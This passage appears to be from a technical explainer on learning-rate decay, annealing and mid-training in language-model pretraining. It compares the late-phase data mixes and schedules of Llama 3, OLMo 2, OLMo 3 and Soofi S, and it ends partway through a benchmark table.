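# Annealing and Mid-Training: How the Last Phases of Pretraining Reweight a Language Model's Data

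## What happens in the last phases of pretraining?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Developers train it in two broad stages. Pretraining fits the network to a large body of text, now often trillions of words. Post-training then uses example answers, preference data and reinforcement learning to turn the network into an assistant.

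In the simplest version of pretraining, the developer uses the same mix of data sources throughout. Many developers now shift the mix towards curated text, mathematics, code and instructions for a short final stretch, and lower the learning rate, the number that sets how far the network's parameters move at each training step, over the same period. Names for this stage include annealing, cooldown and mid-training. The two changes work by different mechanisms, but their effects are easy to confuse because developers usually make both at once.

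### Tokens, losses and steps

Text enters the network as tokens, which are mostly words and word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. The open 2.4-billion-parameter model in *YuLan-Mini* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) has a vocabulary of about 99,000 tokens and processes numbers digit by digit. At each position, the network gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The next-token loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next. This loss is 0.69 for a probability of one half, 4.6 for one in a hundred, and zero for certainty. The pretraining loss is the average over many tokens. Some papers instead report its exponential, called perplexity.

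Computing the loss over trillions of tokens at every turn would cost far too much, so the optimizer works from samples. It takes a batch of text (4.12 million tokens for YuLan-Mini, about a thousand sequences of 4,096) and computes the gradient $\hat g$ of the loss on that batch, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Then it moves the parameters $\theta$ a small distance the other way:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t\,\hat g_t$$

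That is one optimizer step, and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate at step $t$. Training YuLan-Mini on 1.08 trillion tokens takes about 260,000 steps. The usual optimizer, Adam, also divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of how large its gradients have been. The gradient $\hat g$ is only an estimate, and a different batch would have given a different one. The variance of these estimates across batches, called the gradient noise, is inversely proportional to the batch size.

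### Learning-rate schedules

Nearly every run begins with a warmup, in which the rate climbs from around zero to its peak $\eta_{\max}$ while Adam's running estimates settle. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 1–5% of all steps as typical for pretraining. Schedules differ in what comes afterwards. Count $t$ from the end of warmup and let $T$ be the number of steps that remain. A linear schedule lowers the rate by the same amount at every step until it reaches $\eta_{\min}$ at step $T$. A cosine schedule follows

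$$\eta_t = \eta_{\min} + \tfrac12\,(\eta_{\max}-\eta_{\min})\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right),$$

which falls slowly at first, faster in the middle and slowly again near the end. Developers of language models commonly set $\eta_{\min}$ to a tenth of the peak.

Both schedules contain $T$, so the developer has to know the length of the run before it begins, and a wrong guess leads to a higher loss. In *MiniCPM*, Hu, Tu and colleagues (2024) trained a model of 36 million parameters to four different lengths, and each time the cosine whose $T$ matched the length gave the lowest loss. Extending a finished run is also difficult. Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues point out in *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* that the learning rate at the end of a cosine is too low for much further progress, and that raising it again produces spikes in the loss from which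 training recovers slowly.

The warmup-stable-decay schedule (WSD), which got its name from the MiniCPM work, keeps the total length out of most of the run:

$$\eta_s = \begin{cases} (s/W)\,\eta_{\max} & s<W\\ \eta_{\max} & W\le s\le D\\ f(s-D)\,\eta_{\max} & D<s\le S\end{cases}$$

Warmup ends at step $W$, the decay starts at step $D$, and $f$ is any function that falls from 1 towards 0. YuLan-Mini, for example, used 10 billion tokens of warmup, 990 billion at the constant rate and 80 billion of decay. A developer can use the model saved at step $D$, the pre-decay checkpoint, to continue at the full rate if more data becomes available, or to branch off several short decays on different mixes and compare them. The schedule appears to lose little performance compared with a cosine. With a model of 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, Hägele and colleagues got an average benchmark score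 of 46.26 from a cosine and 46.20 from a constant rate with a linear decay over the last 20% of steps. Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Same Loss, Same Noise, Opposite Schedules*, say WSD is now a default in large-model pretraining.

### Why lowering the rate lowers the loss

In a warmup-stable-decay (WSD) run, the loss falls slowly while the learning rate is constant, then drops sharply when the decay begins. Hägele and colleagues found this drop in both training and validation loss even though they kept the same data mix to the end, so it must have a cause other than a change in data.

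The simplest explanation takes a single parameter $x$ with loss $\tfrac12\lambda x^2$. The best value is zero, and $\lambda$ measures how strongly the loss curves. Let the gradient be $\lambda x$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Then the mean square of $x$, written $m$, obeys

$$m_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)^2\,m_t + \eta^2\sigma^2.$$

The factor $(1-\eta\lambda)^2$ pulls $x$ towards the minimum, while $\eta^2\sigma^2$ pushes it away. For a small learning rate, they balance at $m \approx \eta\sigma^2/2\lambda$, the value Singh and colleagues derive for this kind of noise. Multiplying by $\tfrac12\lambda$ gives a loss of about $\eta\sigma^2/4$. At a constant rate, the expected loss levels off at this floor, which is proportional to the rate.

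Once the starting point of $x$ no longer matters, $x$ is a weighted sum of past gradient errors, in which errors older than roughly $1/\eta\lambda$ steps count for little. With a large learning rate, the parameter therefore depends mostly on the last few batches, while a small rate combines errors from many batches, which largely cancel. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, simulates the effect with artificial noise on a simple bowl-shaped loss. The mean loss over the last 50 steps was 0.2142 with a constant rate and 0.0025 with a rate that fell in stages.

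Real networks have billions of parameters, but the formula survives in recognisable form. *Efficient Hyperparameter Tuning via Trajectory Invariance Principle* (2025) takes from Qiu and colleagues (2025) this estimate of the change in loss when a run decays its rate to zero:

$$\Delta L = -\frac14\,\frac{\eta}{B}\,\mathrm{Tr}(P^{-1}\Sigma)$$

Here $B$ is the batch size, $\Sigma$ describes the gradient noise before averaging over a batch, and $P$ is the optimizer's rescaling of each direction. The formula sums the one-parameter floor over all parameters. If it is right, enlarging the batch should have the same effect as lowering the rate. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) reports that multiplying the batch by 16 gave nearly the same validation loss curve as dividing the rate by 16 at the same point, wherever in the run the switch came. *Anytime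 Pretraining* (2026) tested a very large batch, which leaves little noise to remove, and found that a constant rate with averaged parameters generally beat a cosine schedule on all but the shortest runs. That was a stress test of the theory rather than a setting anyone would choose in practice.

Using a low rate from the start would be slow. Each step removes only a fraction $\eta\lambda$ of the remaining error, so a low rate makes almost no progress in directions where the loss curves gently. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares the loss surface to a valley with steep hillsides and a river running gently downhill along the bottom. A high rate carries the parameters far downstream, but they bounce between the hillsides, which keeps the loss high. Decaying the rate damps the bouncing, and the parameters settle near the river, farther downstream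 than a low-rate run would have reached by then.

Its proposers call the river valley a conjecture, but some direct evidence supports it. Wen and colleagues measured the loss along straight lines between saved models. The loss dips and rises again between two checkpoints from the constant phase, as it would on a path across a valley, but falls steadily between two from the decay phase. They also suggest, based on a toy model of word pairs, that highly predictable tokens (often facts) make up the river and tokens with many acceptable continuations make up the hillsides. If so, the decay most improves predictions where the text is open-ended.

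In the small MiniCPM experiments, decaying the learning rate across 10% of the tokens was long enough for this settling, but 2.5% was too short. A decay that is too short can also change which of two training recipes looks better. In an experiment in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026), a regularised run with a higher effective learning rate finished behind its unregularised baseline when the decay took up a tenth of training, but ahead of it when the decay took up three tenths.

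In the one-parameter model, the best WSD schedule decays over the entire run, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not explain why a short final decay works best at scale. They also show that the need for decay depends on the optimizer. If the noise shrinks along with the gradient, plain gradient descent's steps shrink on their own, so it needs no decay. Sign-based methods, which theorists use as stand-ins for Adam, take steps of fixed size, so without decay their loss reaches a floor even in this case.

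Small updates can still have large effects. In the 2.4-billion-parameter MiniCPM, the largest updates to single weights shrank along with the learning rate, while the loss fell faster than before. In the 1-billion-parameter runs of Hägele and colleagues, some benchmark scores but not others jumped when the learning rate began to decay, even though the data stayed the same. A jump in scores near the end of pretraining is therefore weak evidence on its own that the late data were good.

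### Annealing, mid-training and their neighbours

An annealing phase is the final stretch of pretraining, in which the learning rate decays and the data mix often changes too. Mid-training is a separate phase between general pretraining and post-training. It still uses the next-token loss but trains on a smaller, curated data mix, and it often includes the annealing phase. Developers use both terms loosely, so their usage doesn't always match these definitions.

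*A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collects some of the ways developers have used the term "mid-training". For phi-3.5, it meant a phase that adds multilingual and long-context data. For Yi-Lightning, it meant a transitional period with a controlled shift in the data, and for OLMo 2 it was associated with learning-rate annealing and data mixing. "Annealing" is also used inconsistently. *Zamba* (Glorioso, Anthony and colleagues, 2024) applies it to a phase that first warms the learning rate back up, to a higher value than it had at the end of the main phase, and then decays it exponentially and fast. The data for this phase was 60% replay from the earlier pretraining mix and 40% new material.

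The two surveys of October 2025 differ on how annealing relates to mid-training. Tu and colleagues define mid-training as a bridge between pretraining and post-training that strengthens chosen skills with curated data and keeps enough general data to preserve the model's existing abilities. They treat annealing as one phase of mid-training. Mo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Mid-Training of Large Language Models*, treat annealing as the template for the whole stage, in which models pass through "multiple annealing-style phases" that refine the data, adapt the learning rate and lengthen the context, the stretch of text a model can take in at once.

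The definition of annealing affects how many tokens are counted. In the summary table of Mo and colleagues, MiniMax-M1 has an annealing stage of 7.5 trillion tokens, but their text says the learning rate stayed constant for the first 2.5 trillion, so a third of the stage was not annealing in the strict sense. Their figures for Llama 3 are inconsistent, with 40 billion annealing tokens in the table and 40 million in the text. Token counts, data mixes and learning-rate curves are a better basis for comparing late phases across models than the label "annealing".

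Two related terms are easier to define. Continued pretraining also uses the next-token loss, but according to Tu and colleagues, it trains an existing model further on domain data without regard to the original optimizer state or to preserving the earlier data distribution. The usual risk is that the model loses general ability. Post-training uses specialised objectives, such as imitating example answers or maximising a reward. Its boundary with mid-training is not sharp, because developers now include instruction data, once used mainly in post-training, in late pretraining mixes. A "base model" may therefore have trained on many questions and answers before its post-training starts.

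### Where the practice came from

The learning-rate schedule is older than the change of data. Zhai and colleagues used a constant learning rate with a final cooldown in 2022, and people called this schedule trapezoidal after its shape. Glorioso and colleagues see hints of a late switch to better data in Google's reports on Gemini and Gemma, and they credit the MiniCPM paper of April 2024 with the first open description of such a switch.

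Tsinghua University and the company Modelbest first trained MiniCPM at a constant learning rate on about 1 trillion tokens of ordinary pretraining data. They then decayed the rate over about 20 billion tokens, mixing the same kind of data with high-quality instruction data. They added the instruction data during the decay because the loss falls steeply then, and they wanted it to fall on the text closest to actual use. Spreading a small, high-quality dataset over an open-ended run would also have meant repeating it many times.

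To test the idea, Hu, Tu and colleagues decayed the same 2.4-billion-parameter checkpoint twice, once on pretraining data alone and once with the high-quality data mixed in, then gave both versions the same 4 billion tokens of instruction tuning. Mixing in the high-quality data raised the score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, from 27.7 to 42.3, and on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, from 40.0 to 52.6. This version might have scored higher just because it was trained on more instruction data, so they also tried doubling the instruction tuning after a plain decay on their 1.2-billion-parameter model, from 6 to 12 billion tokens, which made almost no difference. Adding the high-quality data during decay improved that smaller model's C-Eval score from 40.9 to 49.1, but its GSM8K score fell from 34.2 to 31.8. Their advice to start specialisation in the decay phase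 is based on these few runs.

In *Does your data spark joy?* (June 2024), Blakeney, Paul and colleagues at Databricks arrived at a similar practice by starting from the data. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens, using an inverse-square-root schedule rather than WSD. They took a checkpoint at 800 billion tokens and changed the data mix for the remaining 200 billion. They dropped the large, lightly filtered web crawl, somewhat reduced the share of the smaller, more filtered one, and increased the shares of domain-specific text and code.

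| Source | Share of the first 800B tokens | Share of the last 200B tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale web crawl | 34.35% | 0% |
| Smaller, more filtered web crawl | 36.70% | 30% |
| Domain-specific text (e.g. Wikipedia) | 7.17% | 35% |
| Code | 21.78% | 35% |

Changing the data mix late in training raised MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 35.69 to 42.59, compared with a run that kept the original mix to the end. GSM8K, a mathematics test, rose from 14.71 to 22.97, and HumanEval, a programming test, from 17.23 to 23.40. When Blakeney and colleagues varied the length of the late phase, MMLU peaked with the new mix used for the last 10% of training, while the mathematics and programming scores were still rising at 30%. They judged 10–20% the best compromise and concluded that the late mix would be a poor choice for the whole run, although they did not train a model on it from start to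 finish.

### The composite objective

A model with such a history has no single training loss. Its composite objective is the sequence of losses, each defined by a data mix and a learning-rate schedule, that together produced the final parameters. Suppose there are $K$ phases, phase $k$ has $n_k$ tokens, $N$ is the total, and $L_k(\theta)$ is the next-token loss on the mix of phase $k$. The tempting summary is the token-averaged loss:

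$$\bar L(\theta) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{N}\,L_k(\theta)$$

If a developer gives only one table of sources for the whole of pretraining, readers can't see how the mix changed at the end. Suppose a model trains on 4 trillion tokens that are 2% mathematics, then on 50 billion tokens that are 20% mathematics. The main phase contains 80 billion tokens of mathematics and the final phase 10 billion, so mathematics makes up 90 billion of the 4,050 billion tokens, or 2.2%. The share rose tenfold in the final phase, and a ninth of all the mathematics came in the last 1.2% of training, but a reader who saw only the 2.2% would conclude that the share had barely changed.

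The shorter the late phase, the less its data mix affects the average over the whole run. In the Databricks run, the late phase took up a fifth of the tokens, enough to raise the overall share of domain-specific text noticeably, from the original 7.17% to 12.7%.

A more serious problem with $\bar L$ is that training never minimises it, because each step follows the gradient of the current mix alone. In the final phase, the optimizer starts from the parameters the main phase produced and lowers $L_K$. The earlier mix contributes to $L_K$ only through replay, which includes some of the old data in the final phase. Swapping the two phases of the invented model would leave $\bar L$ unchanged, but the run would then end on 4 trillion tokens with 2% mathematics and would be unlikely to produce the same network.

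The learning rate doesn't appear in $\bar L$ either. One could weight each token by the learning rate at which the model trained on it. If the rate is constant for the 4 trillion tokens and then falls linearly to zero, the late tokens count half as much on average, and the share of mathematics is 2.1%, lower than before. This correction makes the late phase look even less important because it still leaves out the order of the phases.

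## What did Llama 3, OLMo 2 and later models do at the end of pretraining?

Writing down an actual model's composite objective requires the data mix and learning rate of every phase. Developers publish these in very uneven detail. Meta describes the final phase of Llama 3 in a few short paragraphs, while the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, released the full training data of OLMo 2 and OLMo 3. Every recipe below moves towards curated data at the end, but the late phase varies in length by orders of magnitude, and the recipes also differ in how far the learning rate had fallen when the new data was introduced.

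### A short decay after a long cosine

In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta divides the pretraining of its largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, into initial pretraining, long-context training and annealing. Meta used similar recipes for the versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

During initial pretraining, the learning rate rose linearly to $8\times10^{-5}$ over 8,000 steps, then decayed on a cosine schedule to $8\times10^{-7}$ over 1.2 million steps. The final rate was a hundredth of the peak, whereas a tenth is more common. The batch size grew from 4 million tokens to 8 million very early in the run, and to 16 million after 2.87 trillion tokens of training. Meta used smaller batches at the start for stability and larger ones later for efficiency, but the second doubling also acted partly like a cut in the learning rate.

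Meta summarizes Llama 3's pretraining data as roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. During the run, the team raised the share of non-English text, upsampled mathematics, and cut back subsets that had turned out to be of lower quality. In the later stages it added more recent web pages to update the model's knowledge. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives no dates or amounts for these changes, so it is unclear which part of the run the 25% for mathematics and reasoning describes. The data mix had begun to change well before the phase that Meta calls annealing.

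Llama 3's long-context training used about 800 billion tokens. The team did this late in pretraining because the computation needed for attention, in which the network relates each token to the earlier ones, grows with the square of the text's length. They raised the context from 8,000 tokens to 128,000 in six stages. Before each increase, they checked that scores on short texts had fully recovered and that the model could find a planted sentence anywhere in a text of the current length.

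Meta then annealed the model over the final 40 million tokens, lowering the learning rate linearly to zero while keeping the context at 128,000 tokens. It upsampled very high-quality sources, then averaged checkpoints from this phase to produce the final base model. Elsewhere in the report, Meta describes small amounts of high-quality code and mathematics as useful annealing data and says it left out the training sets of common benchmarks. It doesn't name the upsampled sources, give their shares or say how many checkpoints it averaged.

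The figure of 40 million tokens may be a misprint for 40 billion, the other figure in the survey by Mo and colleagues. At the last batch size in the report, 40 million tokens is less than three optimizer steps, which leaves almost nothing to average. Meta's trial runs of new data sources also used 40 billion tokens.

Meta doesn't state the learning rate at the start of annealing either, but we can estimate it from the other numbers. At the stated batch sizes, the 15.6 trillion tokens of pretraining take about 1.15 million steps, so the cosine decay was nearly complete when annealing began. Unless the team raised the rate again for the long-context stage, annealing lowered it from about 1% of its peak to zero.

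### Separate late runs, averaged afterwards

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) divides the training of the OLMo 2 base models into a long pretraining stage and a much shorter stage called mid-training. The three main models have 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. All three were first trained on a mix of 3.9 trillion tokens, more than 95% of it from the web, with a cosine learning-rate schedule that would have ended at a tenth of the peak rate.

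Only the 13-billion model completed its cosine learning-rate schedule. The team stopped the 7-billion model at about 4 trillion of the planned 5 trillion tokens, and the 32-billion model at about 6 trillion of 6.5 trillion. Work on an earlier OLMo model had suggested that a linear decay to zero could replace the last part of a cosine with little loss in performance. Calculated from the published schedules, the learning rate at the end of pretraining was roughly $6\times10^{-5}$ for the 7-billion model (a fifth of its peak), $9\times10^{-5}$ for the 13-billion model (a tenth), and $7\times10^{-5}$ for the 32-billion model (11%). The rate then fell linearly to zero during mid-training.

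Walsh and colleagues mid-trained the smallest OLMo 2 model, which has 7 billion parameters, three times from the same checkpoint. Each run used 50 billion tokens in a different random order, and the released base model averages the weights from all three. For each of the two larger models, they did three runs of 100 billion tokens and a fourth of 300 billion. They averaged all four, which worked better than averaging only the three shorter runs. The larger models used batches twice the size, so their 100-billion-token runs took as many steps as the smallest model's 50-billion-token runs.

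The reported token totals are therefore larger than the number of tokens in any single run from start to finish. The 7-billion-parameter model's total of 4.05 trillion includes all three late runs, but the longest single run reached 3.95 trillion. The 13-billion-parameter model's official total is 5.6 trillion, and its longest run reached 5.3 trillion.

Meta averaged the parameters of checkpoints from along one decay, whereas the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 team averaged those from the end points of separate decays. The OLMo 2 team tested its method on six candidate mixes with the 7-billion model, using four measures for each. The model averaged from three runs matched or beat the best single run in 23 of the 24 comparisons. In the other, its accuracy on a sample of 200 GSM8K questions was 43.0, compared with 60.5 for the best single run. Walsh and colleagues fairly summarize the benefit as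 consistent, but a developer should still evaluate the averaged model rather than assume it will score as well as the runs that went into it.

They also tested whether a higher learning rate during the main phase would make the late decay more effective. They pretrained models for 300 billion tokens at four peak rates, from $3\times10^{-4}$ to $12\times10^{-4}$, and then decayed each rate to zero over 50 billion tokens. The models with higher peak rates had higher training loss before the decay, but their loss fell more during it, and all four finished with nearly the same loss. In a longer test, with 2 trillion tokens of pretraining and 100 billion high-quality tokens of decay, peak rates of $3\times10^{-4}$ and $6\times10^{-4}$ gave average benchmark scores of 73.8 and 73.9. The model with the higher peak rate scored 2.8 points higher on GSM8K, which the team thought worth further study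 but not yet reliable. These results suggest that the peak rate matters little within that range, as long as it decays to zero.

The data for mid-training, called Dolmino Mix 1124, exists in three sizes. The table shows their composition beside that of the original pretraining mix.

| Source | Pretraining mix | 50B mix | 100B mix | 300B mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages (more strictly filtered in the late mixes) | 95.2% | 47.2% | 50.2% | 51.9% |
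| FLAN instruction data | 0% | 16.6% | 16.7% | 11.3% |
| Stack Exchange questions and answers | 0% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 1.7% |
| Academic papers (peS2o) | 1.5% | 5.9% | 9.5% | 19.4% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.1% | 7.1% | 3.6% | 4.9% |
| Mathematics | 0.6% | 20.8% | 17.5% | 10.8% |
| Code (StarCoder) | 2.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| arXiv papers | 0.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

FLAN is a collection of older language-processing datasets recast as instructions with answers. It makes up about a sixth of the two smaller mixes, so the OLMo 2 base models were trained on billions of tokens of instructions before post-training. Mid-training also changed the amount and kind of mathematics data. In the main phase, this data consisted of web pages and code for proofs. In mid-training it was almost entirely synthetic, and included 6.5 billion tokens of word problems that another language model had rewritten as worked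 solutions and discussions. The team concentrated on mathematics because the pretrained model was weak at it. Unlike Meta, the team included the GSM8K training questions in the mix, but these amount to only 2.7 million tokens.

About 60% of the 50-billion-token mix comes from sources that were also in the pretraining mix, counting the filtered web pages, the papers and Wikipedia. The 7-billion-parameter model had trained for about as many tokens as the pretraining mix contains, so it had probably seen most of these documents once. This part of the mix therefore replays higher-quality pretraining data rather than a random sample of it.

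The columns for the larger mixes also show that a late phase is hard to lengthen because good data runs out. The mathematics collection holds 10.7 billion tokens, which the 50-billion mix uses once and the 100-billion mix twice. Walsh and colleagues report four passes for the 300-billion mix, although the stated share of 10.8% matches three passes. The share of mathematics fell by about half, and the mix included all 58.6 billion tokens of academic papers to help reach its length. The fourth run of the 13- and 32-billion-parameter models therefore differed from the other three in its data as well as its length.

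### Instructions and reasoning traces before post-training

The next generation of models kept the basic arrangement but changed the training data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes base models of 7 and 32 billion parameters that went through pretraining, 100 billion tokens of mid-training and then a long-context stage. The 7-billion-parameter model finished pretraining after 5.93 trillion tokens with a learning rate of $3\times10^{-5}$, a tenth of the peak. The team stopped pretraining the 32-billion-parameter model at 5.5 trillion tokens, when its learning rate was $6.2\times10^{-5}$, about a tenth of its peak.

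Setting the two late mixes of 100 billion tokens beside each other shows what changed.

| Kind of data | OLMo 2 | OLMo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 50.2% | 27.4% |
| Academic papers and other PDFs | 9.5% | 5.0% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks, in original form | 3.6% | 0% |
| Mathematics | 17.5% | 19.2% |
| Code | no separate source | 20.0% |
| Questions and answers | 2.5% | 13.9% |
| Instructions | 16.7% | 6.1% |
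| Reasoning traces | 0% | 8.3% |

The share of web pages fell by almost half. Most of the difference went to code, which OLMo 2 had dropped from its late mix, and to questions and answers, many of which other language models had written from Reddit threads and Wikipedia passages. The share of mathematics hardly changed, and more than half of it is the OLMo 2 collection, reused in full. About 58% of the new mix's tokens are synthetic, according to the labels in its list of sources, whereas the main pretraining mix is mostly natural text.

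The biggest departure from OLMo 2 is the reasoning traces, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering. Developers had mostly taught this style in post-training. Ettinger and colleagues put about 8 billion tokens of these traces into mid-training to prepare the base model for its later versions, one of which reasons step by step. Some of the traces came from other developers' models, including Gemini and QwQ. The instruction data includes examples from the institute's own fine-tuning set, with blank lines between messages instead of the special markers that separate the turns of a chat. The team chose this format after comparing the two in short trial runs.

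OLMo 3 kept filtered web pages and PDFs from the first stage in the mix so that the data distribution would not shift too far. This replayed data makes up 32% of the late-stage tokens, a much smaller share than in OLMo 2, unless one also counts the code, part of which was reworked from a first-stage source.

The team ran mid-training on the 32-billion-parameter model twice in parallel and merged the results. This took about a day and a half, including evaluation, out of roughly 47 days of pretraining. Such a short run helps explain why a developer can try several late mixes on the same model. The OLMo 3 team ran five rounds of full-length trials and briefly fine-tuned the resulting models to see whether gains in the base model lasted.

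After annealing, OLMo 3's pretraining continued with a stage that extended the context from 8,000 tokens to 65,000. In this stage, the smaller model trained on 50 billion tokens and the larger one on 100 billion, a mix of long documents and mid-training data. Meta had extended the context first and then annealed at the full length.

Tencent also introduced post-training material early by including instruction data in the 300-billion-token annealing phase of Hunyuan-TurboS. That phase was three times as long as a mid-training run for OLMo 3 and as long as the longest one for OLMo 2.

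### Annealing for a quarter of the run

A German consortium went much further in the length of its late phase. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, document Soofi S, a model that appeared in July 2026. It has 31.6 billion parameters, of which it uses only about 3.2 billion for any one token. The team trained it between March and May 2026 on about 26.7 trillion tokens, following a warmup-stable-decay schedule in several parts:

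1. The learning rate climbed to $10^{-3}$ in 254 steps and stayed there for 20 trillion tokens.
2. The data mix changed, and over the next 5 trillion tokens the rate fell to $10^{-5}$, quickly at first and then more slowly.
3. The team judged the slope at the end of this decay still fairly steep, so it added 1.58 trillion tokens on the same mix at a constant $10^{-5}$.
4. It then ran a last decay to zero over 0.30 trillion tokens, saw no clear improvement on benchmarks and discarded the result.
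5. Starting again from the end of step 3, it extended the context to a million tokens, using about 0.10 trillion tokens at $10^{-5}$.

Steps 2 and 3 make up a quarter of the model's training tokens. The idea was to train on a broad range of text while the learning rate was high and concentrate on the most valuable data as it fell.

| Category | First 20T tokens | Annealing |
|---|---|---|
| English web | 50.3% | 36.4% |
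| Academic text and encyclopedias | 8.0% | 6.4% |
| Code | 14.6% | 16.4% |
| Reasoning | 10.4% | 11.8% |
| German | 7.2% | 15.3% |
| Mathematics | 6.0% | 5.2% |
| Fine-tuning-style examples | 3.5% | 8.5% |

German's share grew the most, which fits the model's purpose. The architecture and much of the data come from NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano, whose recipe gives all languages other than English a combined 5%. The main phase had repeated the best German web collection more than eight times, so the team replaced it with a newer release for annealing.

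The table's 8.5% understates the amount of fine-tuning-style data. Droste and colleagues put it at about 0.93 trillion tokens, or 15% of the annealing pool, covering subjects such as mathematics, programming, finance, safety and tool use. The gap seems to arise because the table counts science problems in fine-tuning format as reasoning data. Adding them to the 8.5% brings the total to about 0.93 trillion. This figure measures the data the team assembled. Its token counts come from each dataset's description and were not all made the same way. The run consumed 6.58 trillion tokens from a pool of about 6.30 trillion, so the model may have trained on slightly more fine-tuning-style tokens than that.

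Soofi S's training data included worked examples and instructions before the late phase. They made up about 1.57 trillion tokens, or 7%, of the pool for the first 20 trillion tokens of training. Their share of the pool roughly doubled during annealing and rose to about 73% in the long-context stage, the last stage of next-token training.

Droste and colleagues attribute the sharp fall in training loss at the start of annealing to the switch in data, and note that it tracks the falling learning rate. The data switch and the learning rate decay began at the same step, so we cannot separate their effects using the loss curve. The drop may not reflect an improvement in the model, because the losses before and after the switch were measured on different text, and curated text may be easier to predict.

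Two of the steps in this schedule were responses to what the team saw during training, and other runs involved more improvisation. Marin 8B, an open model from Stanford, went through several unplanned cooldowns. A description of only the last phase of such a run would miss earlier periods when the learning rate fell.

### The recipes side by side

The comparison below covers the four most detailed recipes. The OLMo 2 starting rates and the estimate for Llama 3 are calculated from the published schedules.

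| | Llama 3 405B | OLMo 2 | OLMo 3 | Soofi S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Described in | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Walsh and colleagues | Ettinger and colleagues | Droste and colleagues |
| Main phase | 15.6T tokens | 3.9T (7B), 5T (13B), 6.06T (32B) | 5.93T (7B), 5.5T (32B) | 20T |
| Annealing or mid-training | 40M tokens, as printed | 50B per run (7B); 100B or 300B per run (13B, 32B) | 100B per run | 6.58T |
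| Learning rate at the start | Not stated; probably near $8\times10^{-7}$ | About $6\times10^{-5}$ (7B), $9\times10^{-5}$ (13B), $7\times10^{-5}$ (32B) | Main phase ended at $3\times10^{-5}$ (7B), $6.2\times10^{-5}$ (32B) | $10^{-3}$ |
| Learning rate at the end | 0 | 0 | Listed by stage in an appendix | $10^{-5}$ |
| Mix before | 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code, 8% multilingual | 95% web | Web pages, academic PDFs, code and other natural text | 50% English web, 15% code, 7% German |
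| Mix after | More high-quality data, including code and mathematics | About half web, 11–21% mathematics | 27% web, 20% code, 19% mathematics | 36% English web, 16% code, 15% German |
| Instruction data in the late mix | Not described | 11–17% | 6%, plus 8% reasoning traces | About 15% |
| Replay | Amount not stated | Filtered web, papers and encyclopedias, 60% or more | Filtered web and PDFs, 32% | Best tiers of the earlier web data, and earlier code |
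| Averaging | Checkpoints from along the decay | Three runs (7B) or four (13B, 32B) | Two runs (32B) | One checkpoint selected for evaluation |
| Long-context stage | Before annealing, about 800B tokens | None | After mid-training, 50B (7B) or 100B (32B) | After annealing, about 100B |
| Withheld or missing | Late sources and their shares, number of checkpoints averaged, timing of earlier mix changes | Training data released in full | Training data released in full | Text of one licensed newspaper archive; exact token counts by source for the first two phases |

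The learning rate at the start of the late phase differs widely between models. When Llama 3 405B began training on new data, its rate had probably fallen to around 1% of its peak. The OLMo 2 models were at 10–20% of theirs. Soofi S was still at its peak rate when its new mix began, and the rate then fell over trillions of tokens. A finding about late data in one of these models may therefore not apply to another.

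It also helps to check which checkpoint a benchmark score belongs to. The scores that Droste and colleagues report for Soofi S come from the end of step 3, before the long-context stage, which uses a lot of fine-tuning-style data. They describe the annealed model well enough, but later checkpoints have gone through one more phase of training.

Meta did not publish the data mix for Llama 3's final phase, so nobody outside the company can write down the loss that phase minimised. Outside groups can repeat OLMo 2's mid-training from the pre-decay checkpoint on the same documents, or run the same decay on the earlier pretraining mix for comparison.

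## How much do these phases change a model, and which part is due to the data?

After mid-training, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model scored higher overall than the 13-billion-parameter model had at the end of pretraining, although each of the smaller model's mid-training runs added only 50 billion tokens to about 4 trillion. Walsh and colleagues tested their models on ten benchmarks before and after mid-training. They also tested a 1-billion-parameter model, which had a single mid-training run of 50 billion tokens.

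| Benchmark | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 3.3 → 43.8 | 24.1 → 67.5 | 37.3 → 75.1 | 56.2 → 78.8 |
| DROP (reading and counting) | 25.1 → 34.0 | 40.7 → 60.8 | 49.6 → 70.7 | 57.2 → 74.3 |
| Natural Questions (facts) | 16.1 → 20.8 | 29.0 → 36.9 | 34.6 → 46.7 | 40.6 → 50.2 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 26.1 → 51.3 | 72.6 → 79.8 | 80.2 → 83.5 | 88.7 → 90.4 |
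| AGIEval (entrance exams) | 24.5 → 36.3 | 44.6 → 50.4 | 48.2 → 54.2 | 56.8 → 61.0 |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 26.9 → 44.3 | 59.8 → 63.7 | 63.4 → 67.5 | 72.9 → 74.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 11.1 → 16.1 | 27.4 → 31.0 | 31.2 → 35.1 | 38.5 → 43.3 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 50.1 → 54.7 | 74.6 → 78.0 | 80.3 → 81.9 | 85.4 → 88.0 |
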